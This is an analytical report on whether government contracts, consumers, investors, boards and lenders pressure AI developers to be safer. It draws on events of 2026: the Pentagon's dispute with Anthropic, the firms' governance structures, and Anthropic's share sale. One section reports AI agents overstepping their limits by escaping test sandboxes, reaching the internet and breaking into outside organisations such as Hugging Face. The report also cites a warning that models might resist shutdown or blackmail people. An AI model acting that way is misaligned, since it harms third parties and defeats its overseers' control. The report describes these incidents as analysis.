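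In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 pm on Friday the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of Pentagon work. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats seemed inconsistent, since the supply-chain label implied that Claude was a danger to the military, while using the Defense Production Act implied that it was essential. Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

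On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported the formal notice on March 5. Officials had normally reserved the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and no American company had publicly received it before.

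Hegseth implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. That could have been ruinous, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, both sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work, so contractors could keep using it for everything else.

### OpenAI's contract

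OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". It relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies to set the limits, and on technical controls to enforce them. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would stay involved.

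Critics objected that existing law permits a good deal of surveillance. Agencies can, for example, buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers. Altman was also under pressure from users and from employees who had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. On March 2 he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

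The Pentagon apparently could accept limits much like Anthropic's if the law defined them and the supplier did not claim the final say. Or it may have objected less to the limits than to a company arguing about them in public. Courts have disagreed on much the same question.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California case | Washington case |
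|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Largely for Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations |
| Latest position | Still in effect in late September | Rehearing request undecided on November 20 |

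Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had gone further in its brief to the court, arguing that the First Amendment protects the safeguards themselves, as design choices, as well as what Anthropic said about them (EFF, 2026).

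The Washington majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as reasoning that the legal definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse tasks the department believed it had paid for.

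Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly. Anthropic warned in its petition that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and under this reading a refusal that protects the public could count as a defect in the supply chain.

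The designation still stands under the second law. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration filed its opposition on November 18. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

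### What the designation cost Anthropic

The contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which Rahman puts at $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Even the full $200 million would have been little more than two days' revenue.

The wider damage was harder to predict. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the designation could have "devastating consequences" for Anthropic's investors. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. By June, the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). The change took time, and the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

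Other customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and investors valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting employees' unvested shares, on its first day of public trading in November (*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026)). The punishment did not cripple Anthropic, though the company might have grown faster without the dispute.

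Anthropic warned investors that its political troubles could continue. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy" and executives' remarks had drawn criticism from influential politicians. Anthropic said the consequences might include investigations and selective enforcement. They might also include unfavourable treatment in government procurement and security clearances, according to a paraphrase in *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company also said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

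*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could also lead commercial customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list anything that might go wrong in their risk factors, partly to guard against lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that any of this has happened, but better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers regard outspokenness about safety as a commercial risk.

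A government can also hurt a developer in ways that a bank cannot. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). The department later lifted the restrictions. It may have imposed them for reasons unrelated to the dispute over Claude's military use, but a company that depends on government permission has reason to avoid such disputes.

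Smaller developers may learn more from this than Anthropic did. A hypothetical company that earns $1 billion a year, 40% of it from defence, could lose $400 million a year by keeping the same two limits. Its other customers would have to value the limits very highly to make up the difference. If Judge Lin is right about the government's motive, such a company could perhaps keep similar limits without being punished if it didn't talk about them, but then they wouldn't improve its reputation for safety.

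### What public buyers require

US federal purchasing rules require some safety practices, mostly to protect the people affected by an agency's use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and keep them under human oversight. A system that helps decide who receives benefits would count. Agencies need information from their suppliers to do this, so some of the pressure reaches developers. But the rules exempt national security systems, and they don't require developers to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon.

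Following an order Trump had signed in July, the same office added a rule in December 2025 that contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also ask suppliers for documents such as their acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits. A developer could satisfy these rules while spending very little on preventing a catastrophe.

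Military rules more directly discourage suppliers from restricting how their AI is used. In January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause for their contracts. Some senators have proposed a different kind of condition in a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

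California has taken the opposite approach. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to design certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told the state to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. The certifications could reward careful suppliers, though they mostly concern everyday harms rather than catastrophes.

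The European Union comes closest to making catastrophe prevention a condition of sale. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines or, in serious cases, by ordering a model's withdrawal from the market. A developer can't escape the duties by finding a customer who cares less about safety. But the act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude.

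### The rush to Claude

Consumers responded to the dispute almost at once. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37% on February 27 from the day before, and another 51% on February 28. That day, after OpenAI announced its contract, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295%. Anthropic said that its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, though that period included several weeks before the break.

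The 295% rise in app deletions was probably smaller than it sounds. If one in 1,000 ChatGPT users deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 did. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some of those people may have kept using the website.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts people cancelled. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but that figure included people who had only shared its messages or signed up on its website.

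The surge outlasted the first weekend. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that Claude had about 149,000 new American installs on March 2, compared with about 124,000 for ChatGPT. But most ChatGPT users stayed. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, estimated that ChatGPT had about 250 million daily users on phones that day, compared with about 11 million for Claude.

It is much harder to say how many of the newcomers were still using Claude by the summer. There appear to be no separate public figures for them, and both companies released several new models in the meantime. Claude had also been gaining users before the dispute, helped by Super Bowl advertisements in early February.

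Still, this is one of the better examples of consumers putting pressure on a rival. OpenAI changed its contract within three days, while people were deleting its app. Employees and critics were pressing for the same change, so it can't be attributed to users alone. OpenAI also seems to have given up little by changing the wording, because the Pentagon accepted it.

Consumers would need a larger or longer boycott to force a more expensive change. A million subscribers paying $20 each bring in $20 million a month. If they all left over a missing safety practice, it would take 15 months for the developer to lose the $300 million it saved in the earlier examples. If they returned after three months, it would lose $60 million. Free users have even less leverage, since they cost money to serve and bring in revenue only if they see advertisements or later subscribe.

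### What people want and what they can see

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Yet by February 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users worldwide, far more than Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had built much of its public image on safety.

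These facts don't show that people are hypocritical. The survey asked about rules that would bind every developer, whereas one person giving up a favourite chatbot barely changes the risk. Many people also don't choose their model, because their employer provides it or it comes with an app they already use.

Even a determined user would struggle to pick the safest developer. Ordinary users know even less than business customers about how a company tests and guards its models, and they can't send it a questionnaire as a business can. Developers publish long technical reports on their models, but they usually write these reports themselves, and few people will read one before downloading a free app.

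The Pentagon dispute was unusually easy for users to follow and act on. Two companies appeared to make opposite choices on the same day, over a question that could be explained in a sentence, and users could switch in a few minutes. Users can't react in the same way to a decision to spend three fewer weeks testing a model unless an employee, an outside tester or an accident reveals it.

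## Do investors and boards press developers to be safer?

Professional investors can find out much more about a developer than somebody choosing a free app can. The document that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, was 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors also provide the money for the next model, so a developer can't easily ignore them. But most of them want the developer to grow quickly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have designed their boards to limit what investors can demand.

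### What investors can do

Shareholders can sell their shares, which lowers the price if enough do. A lower price makes it more expensive for the developer to raise money and to pay its staff in shares. Before a company goes public, investors can also refuse to fund it, attach conditions to their money or negotiate a seat on the board. Lenders can charge more interest or write conditions into a loan.

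Shareholders usually elect the directors too. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The fund argued mainly that Exxon's neglect of climate change was bad for its own returns.

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to monitor a serious safety risk. Boeing's shareholders did this after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

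An investor who cares only about returns will want a safety practice if skipping it would cost the company more than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a $300 million practice raises the chance of a $20 billion accident by two percentage points. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, skipping the practice adds $400 million in expected losses, so its investors should want the practice. If victims could recover only $5 billion, the added expected loss falls to $100 million, and investors should want to skip it.

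### Owning one company or owning them all

A shareholder who owns a little of everything may have more reason to want safety than one who owns only an AI developer. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in one AI developer and $99 billion in other companies. A safety practice would reduce the developer's value by 2%, which would cost the fund $20 million. It would also lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would reduce the other companies' value by 5%, which is worth about $50 million to the fund. The fund should want the practice, although someone who owned only the developer would not.

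Economists call such investors universal owners. The largest index funds come close, since they hold shares in nearly every big listed company. They could also ask several developers to adopt a practice at the same time, so none would have to worry about falling behind the others.

This has rarely happened, partly because index funds compete mainly on low fees. If one fund spent money on making AI safer, its rivals' customers would benefit just as much. A fund that asks competing companies to slow down may also break competition law. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce production.

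Company law doesn't help much either. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors, alleging that the way they ran the company harmed its shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. Even the Exxon campaign, which large diversified funds supported, is an imperfect test, because its argument was about Exxon's own profits.

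### Votes on AI at four technology companies

American shareholders can propose resolutions for a company's annual meeting, usually asking the board to publish a report. The votes are normally advisory. In 2025 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to request reports on how the companies obtained and used data for AI. None of these proposals passed.

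Shareholder support for AI proposals has varied widely. In December 2024 about 36% of votes at Microsoft favoured a report on where the company got its data for AI. Earlier that year, proposals for reports on AI and misinformation won about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, and a proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board won about 10%.

The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If he voted against the proposal and everybody else voted, the 17% in favor was about 44% of the votes he didn't control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, so at either company a proposal the founders oppose will fail even if every other shareholder supports it.

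These proposals also had little to do with catastrophes, since most of them asked about data or misinformation.

Companies found it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot in 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, used to give its opinion when a company wanted to exclude a proposal. In November 2025 it stopped for most requests, leaving companies largely to decide for themselves. A drop in AI proposals at annual meetings would therefore be weak evidence that shareholders had stopped worrying about AI.

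Shareholder activists sometimes identify a problem before it becomes expensive. Some raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Shareholders might have saved some of this money if they had been able to outvote Zuckerberg, though the activists had to wait for legal pressure to make the harm costly to the company.

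### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

Four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and neither it nor any other investor could vote the directors out. Investors pressed for Altman's return anyway, and some looked into suing. The directors could legally refuse, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. They agreed to his return within five days, once almost all of the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft.

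It is still unclear how much the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Investors then used their money to push OpenAI to become a more ordinary company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could turn their investment into debt if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year. None of these conditions required OpenAI to be safer. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped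 the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The reorganisation in October 2025 created a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop a release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general secured these terms in exchange for not opposing the reorganisation.

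OpenAI's board has strong formal protection from investors who want it to move faster. But the foundation and the company have almost the same directors, including Sam Altman, so a foundation director who thought the company was being reckless would mostly have to persuade people who had helped make its decisions.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic with the New York Times Company, among others. The family that controls the Times elects most of its directors through a separate class of shares. The family's stated purpose is to protect the newspaper's independence, whereas Anthropic's stated purpose in keeping its board independent of investors is to protect its mission.

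Anthropic described five classes of shares in its October 2026 filing, only one of which it was offering to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
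| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders keep their 50.1% without buying more shares, even if they sell some. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them as holding about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options, or roughly 9% of the company. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the single Class F share. Dario Amodei therefore can't outvote everyone by himself, unlike Zuckerberg at Meta.

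The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board only in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether this fulfilled Anthropic's promise that the trust would elect a majority.

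NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so these voters may care less than most about the share price. But they would still be voting on a body meant to oversee their employer.

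This arrangement could last a long time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the founders' special share expires about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. The employees' votes expire with it. The board will then split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Shareholders who wanted to replace the directors would have to win several elections in a row.

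### Who is protected from whom?

In 2024 Billy Perrigo raised the possibility that large technology companies would make their investments conditional on changes to Anthropic's structure. Anthropic appears to have taken this risk seriously, since the filing shows that Google and Amazon have no ordinary vote. If the founders want to delay a model for six months, no group of outside shareholders can replace them with people who would release it.

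Shareholders can't force Anthropic's founders to delay a model. A pension fund that thought Anthropic was taking too much risk with the rest of the economy could complain or sell its shares, but it couldn't win a vote against the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

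The trust is the main check on the founders. If it decided that they had lost their devotion to safety, what would happen next is one of the "murkier aspects" of the structure, according to the Los Angeles Times. The trust's directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they might face the same threat from staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

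Anthropic's duty to the public as a public benefit corporation is also hard to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors neglect this duty, but in a listed company the shareholders suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Someone who was injured in an AI accident but owned no shares couldn't bring such a case.

As long as the founders stay, the structure mostly protects their judgment, careful or not. This is probably better for safety than control by shareholders who want the fastest possible growth, but it would be worse if the founders became less careful than the universal owners, who now have almost no say.

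Investment analysts considered these questions with returns in mind. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the details could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. One uncertainty was whether the Amodeis would have founder control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit structure might make some investors value the shares less.

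### How Anthropic's shares sold

The sale showed no sign that investors disliked the structure. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 per share but charged $83. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Demand may have been lower than that, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them. But about half of the institutions that applied got no shares at all, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so any shares an investor refused over safety would have gone to others.

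Anthropic closed the offering on November 20 at 1.127 billion shares, including a small number that the founders sold (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, the shares brought in about $93.5 billion. Technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use to train models, bought $10 billion of that.

Anthropic warned these investors in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people. It also warned that it might not be able to insure itself against a catastrophe, and that its leaders could make decisions that conflicted with shareholders' financial interests in the short, medium or long term. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that investors were funding "a race to more autonomous AI" while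 the company acknowledged that safety might not keep up.

The day before trading in Anthropic's shares began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics published a statement calling the company reckless. They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The shares still opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17.

Anthropic's shares then fell quickly, closing at $81.91 on November 24, about 16% below their first close and slightly below the offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributes the fall to a wider decline in technology shares, the large number of new shares on the market and how Anthropic's bankers had distributed them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also cites the wider decline, and lists insider sales,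 cheaper open models and a possible slowdown in data-centre construction as future risks to the price. Neither article mentions a change in investors' views of Anthropic's safety.

Analysts gave similar reasons when they valued the shares. In The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026), Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar valued them at $92 each. The risks he named were slower growth, the cost of developing models and competition.

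Safety may still have affected the price. Investors may have paid more because they expected a careful company to avoid lawsuits and keep its business customers, but less because they expected it to delay models, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Anthropic is also very hard to value because its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, so a small premium or discount for safety would not be detectable. The best test would be how the price moves when Anthropic announces a costly delay for safety reasons, but its shares had been trading for only four days by November 24.

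A warning of extinction also might not affect the price, because an investor who feared that outcome would gain nothing by owning something else. Zvi observed that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

### Can a share price slow a safety decision?

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also reports that he promised not to give in to business or political pressure. The voting structure and the roughly $230 billion in cash that Anthropic had after the sale make this promise easier to keep.

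The share price can still put pressure on people shareholders can't vote out. At its price on November 24, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year. Suppose a delay cost it $1 billion in sales, or about five days' revenue at the third quarter's rate, and investors cut its value by 40 times that amount, or $40 billion. Each founder's shares would lose more than $500 million in value. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces the personal loss to about $100 million each. Investors might well treat a single delay as temporary and react much less. But most employees also own shares, and many would notice a fall.

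OpenAI has so far avoided this daily pressure. It confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, and Altman told staff to expect the share sale "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026). The company no longer plans to go public before 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman said OpenAI had delayed the sale to address safety concerns.

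If OpenAI really waited so that it could work on safety, it gave up an early chance to raise money from the public. There is no sign that investors asked it to wait, and falling technology shares later gave it a financial reason as well.

### Lenders

Lenders should prefer caution more than shareholders do, because they don't share in a developer's success. Imagine a company worth $10 billion that owes $6 billion. It could take a gamble that would leave it worth either $18 billion or $2 billion, with equal chances. The gamble would raise the expected value of the shareholders' stake from $4 billion to $6 billion, because they would gain $8 billion if it succeeded and lose only $4 billion if it failed. The lenders' expected repayment would fall from $6 billion to $4 billion, so they would want a loan agreement that prevented the gamble.

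Anthropic owes too little for pressure from lenders to matter much. The Associated Press's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* puts its debt at $6.2 billion, about 0.4% of what investors thought the company was worth. If lenders charged an extra percentage point of interest on all of it because of a safety problem, Anthropic would pay an extra $62 million a year, or about eight hours' revenue.

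Zvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the investment grade that many cautious funds require. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. A safety failure could lower Anthropic's rating by leading to large fines or lost customers, but harm that cost the company nothing would have little effect. The worries lenders expressed before the share sale were about AI companies borrowing too much without a clear path to profit.

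Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion to its landlords and the companies that supply its computing power. More than $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, and Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses what it has ordered. A long pause for safety would reduce its income while most of these bills continued. Anthropic therefore has to sell enough AI to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft, even though they may have little or no vote on its board.

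## Did the market punish developers for the safety incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company was publicly traded yet, so there was no share price to fall, but customers could have stopped paying and private investors could have declined to invest. There is little sign that many did. OpenAI's sales grew faster after the news. Anthropic's growth slowed, but observers mostly blamed the models it was selling rather than the break-ins. Both companies paused some of their work anyway.

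### What happened between July and September

OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face around July 11 and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until July 20, and disclosed the connection the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, without naming them.

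OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing because the staff handling the problem didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so most of these warnings fell outside their review.

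The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April, in six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. Claude's instructions wrongly described the tests as a simulation with no internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta also had an incident in August, and Google had one in September.

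The known victims were mostly third parties. OpenAI said the break-in hadn't affected its customers' data or its products, and both companies said the safeguards on their public models would have prevented what happened in the tests. They had an obvious interest in saying this, but a customer who believed them had no direct reason to leave. In the event studies of pollution, companies lost little reputation over harm to third parties.

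### Sales, users and valuations afterwards

The July to September quarter includes about ten weeks of sales after OpenAI's disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives both companies' revenue for that quarter, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives their losses. The later run rates come from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, and from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

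| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | nearly 50%, faster than before | about 47%, down from more than 140% |
| Operating loss, July to September | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months | $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month |
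| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round | roughly $2 trillion in early December |

OpenAI's growth sped up and Anthropic's slowed down, although OpenAI would probably have suffered more if customers had punished the company with the more alarming incident. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown security flaws to escape, while Claude had reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open.

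Observers pointed to the companies' products to explain this. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also mentioned price cuts. As an earlier section described, Zvi blamed Anthropic's slowdown on unpopular models and the data-retention rule, and also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

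Customers could have reacted quickly. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from customers who pay by use rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, while subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion. So nearly four-fifths of that growth came from customers who could have cut their spending the day after the disclosure.

Some customers may have left over the incidents, but new business more than replaced theirs. ChatGPT's paying customers increased slightly during the quarter, to about 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI also said the run rate of its business sales had doubled. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000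 a year rose from around 1,500 in 2025 to more than 11,900 by the end of September.

OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November, leaving its run rate nearly 20% below what the company had expected. People familiar with its finances told the Wall Street Journal that the main problem was the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming instead. The stall could also be a delayed punishment for the safety incidents, since a large business may need months to change supplier. But Anthropic's sales kept growing in October, although its models had broken into other organisations too.

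Investors were still willing to pay more for OpenAI than before the incident. Reuters reported in late September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI later cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and tried to raise less money. Forlini suggests that slow sales growth may be one reason it has struggled to raise even the smaller amount, and investors told the Wall Street Journal that they were worried about the company's finances. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price a few days after listing but were 45% above it by early December.

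### How a penalty could have stayed hidden

These results are weak evidence that customers don't care about safety incidents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and sales surged. The model's popularity could easily have hidden a loss of customers in July and August.

A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the break-in also had few obviously safer alternatives. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days later, and Meta and Google followed. If buyers lost trust equally in every leading developer, none of them would gain customers from the others. Some businesses might have used less AI as a result, but comparing developers wouldn't show that.

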